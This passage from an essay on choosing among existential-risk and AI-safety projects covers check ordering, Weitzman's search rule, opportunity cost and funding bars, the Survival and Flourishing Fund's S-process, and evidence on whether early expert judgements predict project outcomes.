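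The rule also assumes that a check either passes an idea or rejects it, but an interview may improve the idea. An expert might say that the policy programme would fail with first-year undergraduates but could work with law students. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* (Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar) studies a factory version of this, in which workers can repair an item that fails a test. If an interview is likely to change the plan, the team should hold it before spending much time on checks that would then have to be repeated. Steinhardt made the related point that a failed experiment usually rules out only one way of carrying out an idea. One unsuccessful pilot of the policy programme would not show that every such programme would fail.

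Checks also reject some good ideas. If each of four checks wrongly rejects 10% of good ideas, and these errors are independent, the team loses 34% of its good ideas whatever order it runs the checks in. An extra check may therefore not be worth running, even if it takes only a few minutes.

A check can itself do harm, as when a pilot is run clumsily or an interview spreads the idea of a biological weapon. The harm check should therefore come before any pilot and any interview on a sensitive subject, even if its ratio would place it later. In the example, this adds four minutes per idea.

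### Which idea to investigate first

A founder who can start only one project wants the best one on the list and may not need to finish checking the others. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of this problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a fee for opening it. The searcher opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and keeps the best reward.

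Weitzman gave each box a reservation value z, which is the solution to

cost = E[max(V − z, 0)]

V is the uncertain value of the reward, measured in the same units as the cost. The right-hand side is the average amount by which V exceeds z, counted as zero when V is lower. If the searcher already had a reward worth exactly z, opening this box would only just be worth the cost. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of z and stop once the best reward so far is higher than the z of every unopened box.

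Suppose project A has a 50% chance of being worth 10 units and costs 1 unit to check, while project B has a 4% chance of being worth 100 and costs 2 to check. Either is worth nothing if it fails. Let z be the value of a fallback option at which checking a project just breaks even. For A, 1 = 0.5 × (10 − z), so z = 8. For B, 2 = 0.04 × (100 − z), so z = 50. The team should check B first because its z is higher, even though A has a higher average value (5 units against 4) and costs less to check. The team can stop if B turns out well, but B is still worth checking if A turns out well.

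The order matters little in this example. Starting with B gives an expected value of 5.84 units after costs, and starting with A gives 5.80. Checking B at all matters much more, because checking only A would give the team 4 units. Weitzman's rule is therefore most useful as a warning against dropping long shots just because their average value is low.

Weitzman's rule is less useful for a team that can check only one idea, such as a team with 100 hours and a method that takes 80. Weitzman pointed out that the rule may fail if the searcher cannot open all the boxes. With time for a single check, the team should choose A, which gives it 4 units after costs, over B, which gives it 2.

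Where a long shot ranks also depends on its chance of success, which nobody can estimate well. If B's chance were 2% instead of 4%, its reservation value would fall from 50 to zero, and it would be barely worth checking. B ranks ahead of A only if its chance is above about 2.2%. Few teams could tell a 2% chance from a 4% chance after reading a paragraph about a project.

How bad a project would be if it failed does not affect its reservation value, as long as the check would reveal the problem and the team would then abandon the project. The risk that the check itself causes a disaster does matter. Weitzman suggested in a footnote that his model could include a chance that opening a box causes an accident, which destroys all the rewards and ends the search. If β is the chance of avoiding an accident, a project that is worth R with probability p and otherwise nothing has

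z = (βpR − c) / (1 − β(1 − p))

A 5% chance of an accident lowers B's reservation value from 50 to about 20, and a 15% chance puts B below A. These figures understate the danger, because an accident in the model only wipes out the rewards, while a real one could leave the world worse off than before the search.

Weitzman assumed that one check reveals everything about an idea, but teams often learn in stages. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes a version with multiple stages. After each stage, the team recalculates the idea's reservation value and continues with whichever idea has the highest. For example, the team could split B's check into a desk check that costs 0.5 and an interview that costs 1.5. If the desk check rejects 80% of ideas like B and never rejects a good one, the team would need the interview only 20% of the time. The expected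 cost of checking B would then fall from 2 to 0.8, and its reservation value would rise from 50 to 80. If B passes the desk check, its value rises to 92.5 and the team arranges the interview. If B fails, the team moves on to A.

A quick check that rejects most bad ideas reduces the expected time needed to investigate a long shot, so more long shots are worth investigating.

Checking one idea can also teach the team about others. If an interview shows how hard it is to place graduates in government, every policy fellowship on the list looks less promising. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) adapts the rule by updating the probabilities and recalculating the reservation values after each box is opened. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should start with boxes that reveal a lot about the others. If a longlist had 12 policy fellowships,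 the team would check early whether any policy fellowship could work.

Sometimes a team should skip a check. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, examined a searcher who may take a box without opening it. In the example, if B fails, A is the only project left, and at worst it is worth nothing. Ignoring the cost of launching A, launching it unchecked would yield 5 units on average, and checking it first would yield 4. But if a failed A did 20 units of harm, launching it unchecked would yield −5 units on average, and the check would be worthwhile.

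### Whether to ask insiders before or after desk checks

The right order of checks depends on what the team wants to ask. People who trust insiders, as Snodin came to, want to consult them early, while people who favour scoring usually wait until desk checks have shortened the list.

An interview about a single idea should come after the search for existing work because of the time it takes, however good the expert's judgement is. A six-hour interview would have a ratio of 6 even if the expert rejected every idea, compared with 3.3 for the search.

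A conversation about the whole field should come before the search, because searching first would not shorten the conversation. A six-hour conversation that eliminates more than six of 300 ideas saves more search time than it takes. It may also add ideas to the list. Charity Entrepreneurship contacts experts and key organisations while it is still collecting ideas, well before it interviews people about individual ideas.

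A team could also ask experts to skim the list. In its 2020 round, Charity Entrepreneurship planned to spend about five minutes per idea on expert views in the first sort. That is possible only if each interview covers many ideas. A five-minute check should come before the one-hour search if it rejects more than 2.5% of ideas. However, skimming 300 ideas would take 25 hours of experts' time. If the team counts an expert's hour as ten of its own, the skim should come first only if it rejects more than 25% of ideas.

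These calculations cover only cost. People who want to consult insiders early also worry that generalists will drop ideas whose value only a specialist can see. Changing the order would not prevent this if ideas have to satisfy both groups, because an idea that only the insiders like will fail whichever group sees it first. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether generalists should have a veto.

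To save these ideas, the team would have to keep any idea that either group supports. To minimize total time, it would then start with the check that has the lowest ratio of time per idea to probability of acceptance. If three generalists spend two minutes each on an idea and accept 10%, the ratio is 60 minutes. If an insider spends five minutes and accepts 5%, it is 100 minutes. The generalists should still go first, but the insiders should then check the ideas the generalists rejected, since the others are already accepted.

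In 2023, Rethink Priorities' insiders saw only the top-scoring ideas. The organization could have shown one insider 30 randomly chosen rejected ideas, which would have taken about two and a half hours at five minutes each.

A team looking for long shots could ask an insider which of the team's 30 ideas would be most valuable if it worked, and what would have to be true for it to work. The answers would help the team estimate how large a success would be and how likely it is, the two numbers that matter most for a reservation value.

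## What a project should be compared with

A project can do good and still be the wrong choice, because the people and money it uses might have done more good elsewhere. The value of their next best use is the project's opportunity cost. Suppose a project is worth 8 units. If its opportunity cost is 3, choosing it is a gain of 5. If its opportunity cost is 9, choosing it is a loss of 1, even if the project succeeds.

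This loss is easy to overlook because nobody observes it. A founder can count the students who finish her programme, but not the papers her deputy would have written if he had stayed at his think tank.

The argument holds only if the people and money could otherwise go to other work on existential risk. Suppose a donor would otherwise give to his old university, or a volunteer would otherwise spend her evenings gardening. A project that relies on them takes almost nothing from other work in the field, so it is worth doing if it does any good at all. But most projects to reduce existential risk rely on a few funders and a small pool of experienced people, so their opportunity costs are high.

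Money may not be the scarcest thing a project uses. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main funding partner, Good Ventures, but had to close an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time on strategy and headhunting. Suppose two grants cost the same. One is worth 10 units and takes 200 hours of staff time, and the other is worth 6 units and takes 50 hours. The first is better value for money, but a funder with plenty of money and only 200 hours could make four grants like the second, worth 24 units in total.

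### Four different comparisons

People who call a project worthwhile may be comparing it with doing nothing, with what others would do anyway, with the other candidate projects, or with the least promising grant a funder would still make. The same project can do well in some of these comparisons and badly in others.

In the earlier example of the student policy programme, 8 students go on to work on AI policy, but 6 would have done so anyway. Suppose the programme costs $200,000, the next best idea on the list would add one career for the same money, and the funder's least valuable grant adds one career per $50,000.

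| Compared with | Careers in AI policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 8 against 0 | +8 |
| What others would do anyway | 8 against 6 | +2 |
| The next best idea on the list | 2 added against 1 added | +1 |
| The funder's last grant | 2 added against 4 added | −2 |

Almost every project looks good compared with doing nothing, so that comparison is mainly useful for catching projects that do harm. In the last two rows, the team has to use the 2 careers the programme adds, not the 8 it appears to produce. Using 8 would make the programme seem twice as good as the funder's last grant, when it is only half as good.

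Comparing the ideas on a list with each other shows which one is best, but not whether it deserves funding, since the best of 300 ideas may still be worse than what the funder already supports.

Often, others would eventually do the same work, and a project only makes it happen sooner. Rethink Priorities included better technology for monitoring and evaluating AI systems among its 2023 ideas, and argued that speeding it up could matter even if companies would eventually build it. Suppose such tools are worth 3 units for each year of use, and a company would otherwise produce them two years later. The project is then worth 6 units. It could be worth far more if governments settle their AI rules during those two years, and almost nothing if the tools only become useful afterwards.

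What would happen without a grant also depends on other funders. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) described how he took this into account when evaluating applications to the fund, which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his donations. He thought that METR, an applicant that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, did great work. But many other donors thought so too, so he put a low value on giving it a large grant and favoured groups that would struggle to find another funder. If another donor would have given METR the same money, the fund's grant mainly frees that donor to support something else, so the grant is worth only as much as the donor's next choice.

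He also strongly marked down all programmes that recruit and train people, partly because he expected other evaluators to favour them. So the student policy programme would have lost points however well it compared with similar programmes.

If every funder reasons this way, each may leave a good project to the others, and nobody will fund it. Funders can avoid this by deciding in turn. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had the same largest donor as another grant programme, Lightspeed Grants, and a similar pool of applicants (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Lightspeed set its amounts first, and the fund then decided how much to add. The aim was to avoid giving anyone too much, but this would also prevent two funders from each waiting for the other.

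### What funders have said about their bar

A founder can't examine every grant a funder might make instead, but the funder can summarise them in one figure, its funding bar. For existential risk, the bar can be a price for one basis point of risk reduction.

In 2021 Linch Zhang, who later led the search for megaprojects at Rethink Priorities, asked other effective altruists how much they would pay for a given reduction in existential risk. His own answers depended on how reliable the estimate was and how urgent the grant was.

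| Price of one basis point | Basis points per billion dollars | Zhang's view in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10 | Fund it, if the estimate is robust |
| $300 million | 3.3 | Probably fund it if it is urgent |
| $1 billion | 1 | Probably don't fund it yet, but pay for research and early work |
| Well over $10 billion | Well under 0.1 | Don't fund it, with some exceptions |

A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work to reduce existential risk, informally gave similar numbers. Another experienced grantmaker made a very rough guess of $1 billion. A figure that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had used implied about $20 billion, but she had offered it as a cautious estimate of what a very large sum could still achieve. These prices span a 200-fold range, so whether a project looks worth funding could depend on which one it is compared with.

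The invented security project discussed earlier shows how hard it is to apply such a bar. Its central estimate was 0.9 basis points per billion dollars, or about $1.1 billion per basis point. At that price, Zhang would have leaned against funding it, though he might have paid for more research. The average, however, was about 3 basis points per billion dollars, or roughly $330 million per basis point, which is close to what he would have paid for an urgent grant. But he wanted robust estimates, and the estimates for this project spanned a 170-fold range.

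Zhang worked backwards from a project that people had recently come to think worth funding. A friend of his instead divided all the money available by all the remaining risk, then adjusted for the difference between an average project and the next one. If $50 billion were available and the total risk were one in six, or about 1,670 basis points, the average price would be $30 million per basis point. The next basis point should cost more than that if funders have chosen the cheapest reductions first. In 2022 Zhang warned that his own figures were not robust and said he did not want people to base large decisions on them. He also saw more reasons to think his figures for the cost of a basis point were too low than too high.

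The funding bar for a project is different from the most its risk reduction could be worth. With 8 billion people alive, reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves 800,000 lives on average. The best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, and at that rate the reduction is worth $4 billion. But if other projects can provide the same reduction for $100 million each, a funder who pays $4 billion for one could have bought 40. Counting future people raises the maximum, but it is unclear by how much. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* gives six estimates of how many beings an extinction would destroy, and they cover an enormous range.

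The same project might be funded one year and rejected a few years later, because the standard it has to meet depends on the other applications. In 2021 Zvi found few great applications and could fund everything he thought good enough. By 2024 there were more than twice as many applications and they were better on average, so he could not fund even all the ones he was enthusiastic about.

The standard a project must meet also depends on how much money it seeks, because funders make grants of different sizes. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists a fund that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, while grants from Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind start at $200,000. A founder seeking $50,000 therefore competes with different projects than one seeking $5 million.

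### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process", which shows how valuable a grant must be to get funded. Its evaluators, called recommenders, state how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant. A computer program then goes through the recommenders in turn, giving each one's next $1,000 to the applicant for whom that recommender values it most, given what the applicant has already received. The recommenders discuss the result and revise their figures, and Tallinn decides how much influence each of them has.

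Here is a small example with two recommenders, Ana and Tom, and steps of $100,000. Each cell gives the value of the applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana | Tom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security advisers | 10, 6, 2 | 6, 5, 1 | 8, 5.5, 1.5 |
| Model testers | 8, 7, 5 | 6, 5, 3 | 7, 6, 4 |
| Student policy programme | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 2 | 4.5, 3.5, 1 |

If Ana had $400,000 to herself, she would give $200,000 each to the security advisers and the model testers. The last $100,000 she gives is worth 6, which is her funding bar. If she had another $100,000, she would give it to the testers, and her bar would fall to 5.

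Now suppose Ana and Tom have $200,000 each. Ana starts with the security advisers (10), and Tom chooses the student programme (9). Ana then chooses the testers (8), and Tom chooses the student programme again (7). The student programme gets half the money even though Ana thinks it is worthless. If the fund used their average values instead, it would give $200,000 each to the advisers and the testers, and nothing to the student programme.

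The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. One example is a research group called Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), three recommenders on a special "Freedom Track" accounted for $1,002,000 of the group's $1,014,000, most of it as a pledge to match other donations. A simulated recommender that used everyone's average values gave the group nothing.

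Like hits-based giving, this system depends on the enthusiast being right. Recommenders who object strongly can publicly disown a grant, which the fund marks with an asterisk, but the grant can still go ahead. In 2025 two grants had asterisks, and one of them, for $667,000, had two. The simulated average recommender limits lone enthusiasts' influence only slightly, since it directed about a tenth of the money.

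The shape of the value curve also affects how much an applicant gets. In 2021 recommenders entered the value of an applicant's first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value fell in between. If it fell in a straight line and the bar was half the value of the first dollar, an applicant who could use $100,000 would get $50,000, and one who said they could use $500,000 would get $250,000. This gave applicants a reason to ask for too much. By 2024 recommenders could build the curve from several straight pieces, so they could value the first $100,000 highly and anything more at almost nothing. Zvi also adjusted his ratings to avoid rewarding inflated requests, though he suspected that asking for somewhat more still helped applicants on average.

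The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated how the fund would have distributed an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million, which reveals the projects closest to its funding threshold. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence was not on the fund's original list of grants, but would have received $360,000 of the first $5 million and $150,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which already had $548,000, would have received $220,000 of the first $5 million and $990,000 of the next $10 million. The association was among the first priorities for extra money but needed little, while METR could use a lot of money at a slightly lower value per dollar.

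The bar in any one round is still uncertain because the budget can grow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, after estimating $10 million to $20 million. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that it also exceeded its estimates in most rounds from 2020 to 2024. A strong application may therefore enlarge the round instead of taking money from another applicant. In that case, the opportunity cost is whatever Tallinn would have done with the money later.

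### How a hopeless idea can change the winner

A simpler way of rescaling, like the z-scores described earlier, makes a ranking depend on which ideas are on the list. Suppose a weighted factor model gives impact a weight of 0.6 and ease a weight of 0.4. Project A scores 10 on impact and 2 on ease, and project B scores 6 on both. The team rescales each criterion so that the lowest score on the list becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds a third project, C, which comes last.

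| Projects on the list | A's total | B's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| A, B and C, with C scoring 0 on impact and 0 on ease | 0.73 | 0.76 | B |
| A, B and C, with C scoring 0 on impact and 20 on ease | 0.60 | 0.45 | A |

The order changes even though A and B have not, because a weight of 0.4 is the value of moving from the lowest ease score on the list to the highest. When C scores 0 on ease, that range is 6 points, so B's 4-point lead over A in ease is worth 0.27, just enough to outweigh A's lead on impact, which is worth 0.24. When C scores 20, the range is 18 points and B's lead in ease is worth only 0.09. Z-scores would produce the same three winners.

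Someone could therefore make B win by adding a useless idea to the list. The winner could also change by accident, for example when a team drops its weakest ideas and recalculates the remaining scores.

The team can prevent this by fixing the scales before it sees the ideas. If impact always runs from 0 to 10 and ease from 0 to 20, A gets 0.64 and B gets 0.48 in all three cases. The choice of scale still matters, because B would have beaten A if the team had fixed ease at 0 to 6. So the team should decide how many points of ease are worth one point of impact, and choose the scales and weights to match.

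### Areas that turn out to be crowded

Other people's plans are the hardest part of any comparison to check. Snodin found at least one area more crowded than his team's fairly thorough first look had suggested, and came to expect that areas of this kind would be less neglected than they seemed.

A gap that a team finds may not be real, because its search can miss existing work. Suppose a team looks at 100 areas, of which 30 have a real gap and 70 already have someone doing the work. If its search finds the existing work in 80% of the occupied areas, the team will see 44 apparent gaps, of which 30 are real and 14 are areas where it missed the work. Nearly a third of the apparent gaps are false, although the search was right about 86 of the 100 areas. Unannounced projects make the problem worse. Published lists of gaps do too, because several readers may decide to fill the same one.

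A team can account for a possible competitor when it estimates a project's value. If a project is worth 8 units without a competitor and 3 units with one, and there is a 32% chance that a competitor exists, the project's expected value is about 6.4 units.

A crowded area may still have room for another project. In 2023, Rethink Priorities called training for AI alignment researchers relatively crowded and named five existing programmes, but thought that improving these or starting new ones could still be valuable. If there are more good applicants than places, a sixth programme may add almost as much as the fifth did. A second database of AI incidents would probably add much less, since most users need only one. Rethink Priorities proposed an ambitious database of this kind, but knew that several organisations, including the OECD, were already planning ways to report incidents. It advised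 any founder to talk to them first.

### Whether comparison gets in the way of action

A team that compares every proposal with the best conceivable alternative may never start anything, because somebody can always imagine a better project. Weighting each alternative by the chance that someone would carry it out avoids this problem. Suppose a team's project is worth 8 units and an alternative is worth 9, but the alternative has no founder and only a 30% chance of happening if the team gives up its own project. The alternative is then worth 2.7 units on average, so the team's project is a gain of 5.3. If the alternative has a founder who is ready to start and lacks only the money, the funder should give it much more weight.

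A funding bar also makes comparison quicker, because an evaluator can check each project against one standard instead of every other project. Zvi had well over 100 applications to assess in 2024. He read most of them once, judged whether they had a realistic chance of reaching his bar, and spent more time only on those that did. He admitted that this favoured people he already knew or trusted, and that he had probably missed good projects he did not have time to investigate.

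A project should be compared with saving the money for later, as well as with rival projects. Waiting has drawbacks too. In 2021 Zvi was comfortable holding money back for a future round, but by 2024 he favoured spending much faster, because he thought that highly advanced AI might arrive soon and that governments would shortly settle much of their approach to regulating it.

### Projects that depend on each other

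A funder who ranks projects one at a time assumes that the value of each doesn't depend on the others. Suppose a search for new alignment researchers is worth 2 units alone and a new research organisation is worth 3, but together they are worth 9 because the organisation can hire the people the search finds. If each costs $1 million and the funding bar is 4 units per million dollars, the funder would reject both projects when considering them separately, but would fund them as a pair because together they provide 4.5 units per million.

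Rethink Priorities noticed several such links between projects on its own list. It was unclear whether existing alignment groups could grow fast enough to absorb the people a talent search would bring in. A team of engineers for hire might work well with a project to help AI capabilities researchers move into safety. Some prizes for alignment research might first need new tools that let entrants study AI models without copies of the models spreading.

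Some projects reduce each other's value. Two policy programmes that recruit from the same universities may be worth 5 units each alone but only 6 together, so a funder who has already supported one should value the other at 1. A ranking based on each project's separate value would put both near the top, and a funder who worked down the list would pay for both.

The S-process accounts only partly for interactions between projects. Recommenders enter a separate value curve for each applicant, so they can't directly state that one grant is worth more if another goes ahead, but they can revise their figures after seeing a provisional allocation. A team with a shortlist can similarly ask, for each pair of projects, whether carrying out one would change the value of the other. This takes little time for a short list, since five projects form only ten pairs.

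## Whether early judgements pick the better projects

All three views assume that somebody can tell better projects from worse ones before anyone carries them out. Teams that score many ideas rely on quick scores, teams that estimate value explicitly rely on their calculations, and teams that start from insiders rely on those insiders' opinions. Each method needs to predict later results better than chance. If it doesn't, the team might as well pick a project at random and spend the time saved on running it.

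Testing a method requires comparing its early judgements with a later result. The easiest result to observe is the team's own later opinion. When Rethink Priorities estimated a 40% chance of dropping any idea on its 2023 list after more research, it was predicting its own later opinion, which could also be wrong. A project's output, such as published papers or students placed in policy jobs, is a better test but takes years to appear. The effect on existential risk would be the best test, but nobody can observe it.

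### Why agreement is not accuracy

Without a later result to check against, researchers can still measure how often raters agree, but raters who often disagree can be accurate as a group. Suppose five people compare pairs of projects, and each independently picks the better one 60% of the time. Any two of them agree on 52% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips. The majority of the five is right about 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 such people would be right about 85% of the time.

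People can also agree completely and still do no better than chance. Suppose all five prefer whichever proposal is better written. They agree on every pair, but if good writing has nothing to do with a project's value, they pick the better project only half the time, and adding another 20 people with the same habit would not help.

Disagreement limits how accurate raters can be on average, because when two raters disagree about which of two projects is better, one of them is wrong. If they agree on 60% of pairs, they make at least 40 errors between them in every 100 pairs, so their average accuracy can't exceed 80%. In general, the limit is (1 + agreement) ÷ 2. Low agreement can therefore show that raters make many mistakes, but raters who usually agree could still be making many of the same mistakes.

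### Six researchers and nine grants

Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to estimate how much good each of nine grants had done. The grants were then four years old, and included one for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI and one for policy seminars at the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington. He chose researchers whose judgement he trusted and who knew something about AI safety. The experiment tests whether people agree in hindsight, which should be easier than predicting.

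Most participants valued the grants in two ways. They first compared pairs of grants, using the tool described earlier. They then compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and each reference grant with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. Each method produced a 90% range for every grant.

The same person's two ranges for a grant often contradicted each other. Five people used both methods on all nine grants, and in 19 of the 45 resulting pairs, the ranges did not overlap. One researcher's ranges did not overlap for six grants, and another's for only one.

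Some pairs of ranges would fail to overlap by chance, but fewer than the 42% seen here. Two ranges that both contain the true value must overlap, so a pair can fail to overlap only if at least one range misses that value. If each 90% range misses it 10% of the time, this happens in at most 20% of cases on average. Sempere also thought the ranges were too narrow, and suggested that some participants may have estimated average values when he wanted the whole range of possible values.

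About a month later, participants discussed the grants for an hour and then made new estimates, which this time mostly agreed. All six final ranges for the Oxford grant overlapped, on a scale where the values of the nine grants added up to about 100. However, one ran from 0.1 to 1,000, wide enough to overlap with almost any other. Two others, 48 to 90 and −16 to 54, overlapped only slightly, and the second allowed for the grant having done harm.

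Sempere considered the convergence a weak sign of accuracy. The participants may have learned relevant facts from each other, or given in to social pressure. He suggested asking a separate group to value the same grants to see whether a different discussion leads to the same answer.

Many of the researchers attributed most of the total value to a single grant. Before the discussion, one of them assigned 71% of it to the Oxford grant, 3.3 times as much as to the next best. If such estimates are roughly right, a funder's success depends mainly on whether it funds the one outstanding project, and very little on how it ranks the others.

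Sempere, an experienced estimator, also tried an explicit estimate for the Oxford group. He multiplied the chance that developers would build human-level AI before 2030 (12%), that this would happen in Britain (30%), and that DeepMind would do it (90%) by an increase in the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He reported a reduction in existential risk of 8.1 basis points, but these numbers multiply to about 16, because his calculation seems to have included the initial 50% as an extra factor. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges in the same article, he got 52 basis points, more than six times the figure he first reported.

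### How one fund's grants turned out

A funder's record is closer to a test of prediction, because the funder chose before the results were known. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the fund chose that round's grants through a mixture of independent voting and discussion. At least two years later, Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what had become of the grants from that round and the previous one. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and judged the other 23, mostly from brief online searches.

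| Result | Grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or exceeded expectations. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is closer to these grants' share of the money. The 48% rate would stay the same if the six grants with unknown outcomes all failed, and would rise to 74% if they all succeeded. He was first inclined to count missing information as failure, but when he followed up some of these grants, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find.

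The categories compare each grant's results with expectations, and Sempere judged both after the fact. A grant could count as a success because he expected little from it, even if it achieved less than a grant he rated as disappointing. One success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere pointed out that the grant's value depends on whether the videos lead viewers to become researchers or donors, which he could not measure.

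Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better than the others. This supports choosing founders by their record, but the method may have exaggerated the difference. People with established careers usually have a larger presence online, so a reviewer who relies on searches will find more of their results.

The review also can't tell us whether the fund chose well, because Sempere had no information on rejected applicants.

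### Fifty-three specialists rate research directions

The largest published set of expert ratings in this field comes from a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, of whom only 53 did. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance (whether solving its main problems would greatly reduce severe harm from AI) and for tractability (whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to measurable progress). *Expert Survey* multiplies the two averages to give a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

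Respondents rated only the areas they knew, so most areas received few ratings. The survey excluded 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question. The top-ranked area, research on how new abilities emerge as AI models grow, had a perfect 5 for importance, but only three people rated its importance. If a fourth had given it a 3, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to about 19.1, and it would have ranked joint fourth.

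Ranks in the middle of the list are even less reliable. For example, one area rated by four people averaged 4 on both questions, which gave it a promise score of 16 and put it 19th. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, each average has a standard error of 0.5. The promise score then has a standard error of about 2.8, assuming the errors are independent. Scores within one standard error of 16 range from roughly 6th place to 43rd.

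The specialists agreed about some areas much more than others. Sixteen of them rated research on detecting hidden abilities in AI models, and the variance of their scores was 0.38 for importance and 0.20 for tractability. Twelve rated the design of AI systems whose safety can be verified, with variances of 2.63 and 2.97. Scores chosen at random from 1 to 5 would have an average variance of 2, so these twelve disagreed more than random raters typically would. This suggests that they fell into opposing camps, and that their average importance score of 3.92 represents neither camp well.

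A high rank may also reflect who did the rating. Respondents chose areas close to their own expertise, so different people rated different areas. If specialists in one subject are more enthusiastic about their own work than specialists in another, their subject will rank higher even if it is no better. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this because the survey was anonymous. They were encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents saw at least one area as both important and tractable, but people rating their own specialities would probably say so anyway.

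The survey has no results to compare the ratings with, but its tractability ratings could be tested. They are forecasts about a stated sum and period, and the survey also included a question about how to measure progress in each area. If funders put about $10 million into several areas with different tractability scores, someone could later check whether the areas with higher scores made more progress, though this wouldn't test the importance ratings.

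### Research ideas before and after somebody tried them

Research on language models offers a more direct test, because a project can take only a few months and produce results others can judge. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out ideas that other experts had rated. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24. Each of the 43 researchers received a random idea from a topic they had chosen, spent an average of 103 hours on it, and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

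The random assignment is useful because it meant the study included ideas with low ratings, whereas funders normally carry out only the ideas they rate highly.

The table shows average scores out of 10 before and after the work, and the correlation between the two scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that early scores predicted later ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that early scores did not help predict later ones.

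| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation | AI ideas, before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | −0.08 | 5.8 → 4.7 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 0.21 | 5.7 → 3.9 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 0.02 | 6.0 → 4.1 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 0.16 | 5.4 → 3.4 | −0.09 |

Before anyone tried them, the AI ideas scored higher on every measure. Afterwards they scored lower on every measure. With so few ideas, this final difference could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' larger fall in scores is much harder to explain that way. A team that had chosen the ideas with the highest early scores would have chosen mostly AI ideas and gained nothing by it.

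Within each group, early scores barely predicted which ideas would do well. But the samples are small. For the overall score of the human ideas, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.6, so early ratings could still be moderately useful.

The later scores are also opinions, so early ratings look less accurate than they are. Suppose the true correlation between an idea's promise and its result is 0.5, but half of the variation in each set of ratings is noise. The observed correlation would then be 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25. Differences in skill among the people who carried out the ideas would reduce it further.

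Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out why the scores had changed. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see whether it had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons, badly chosen measures and heavy computing requirements, which they had mostly overlooked in the proposals.

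Some proposals had gained points for plans that turned out to be impractical. One AI idea involved native speakers of several languages judging a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an automatic check instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judgement. Six AI ideas had a human evaluation replaced in this way, but leaving them out did not change the main results. A two-minute score of a policy programme could likewise be too high if the proposal promises mentoring by senior officials who would not have the time.

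The study tested how well people judge ideas separately from whoever will carry them out. The researchers who carried out the ideas had not chosen them and could not change their central methods. People who pick founders before ideas would expect ideas to do badly under these conditions. The results are compatible with that view but can't confirm it, because the study did not include researchers working on their own ideas.

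### Choosing the better of two ideas

Experts may judge more accurately when they only have to pick the better of two ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this with published papers that compare two methods for the same task, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training. The better idea was whichever won on more of the standard tests in the paper. Twenty-five researchers, in groups of five, judged 45 pairs in topics they knew, spending about nine minutes on each pair.

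The majority of each group chose correctly for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what chance would produce. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect.

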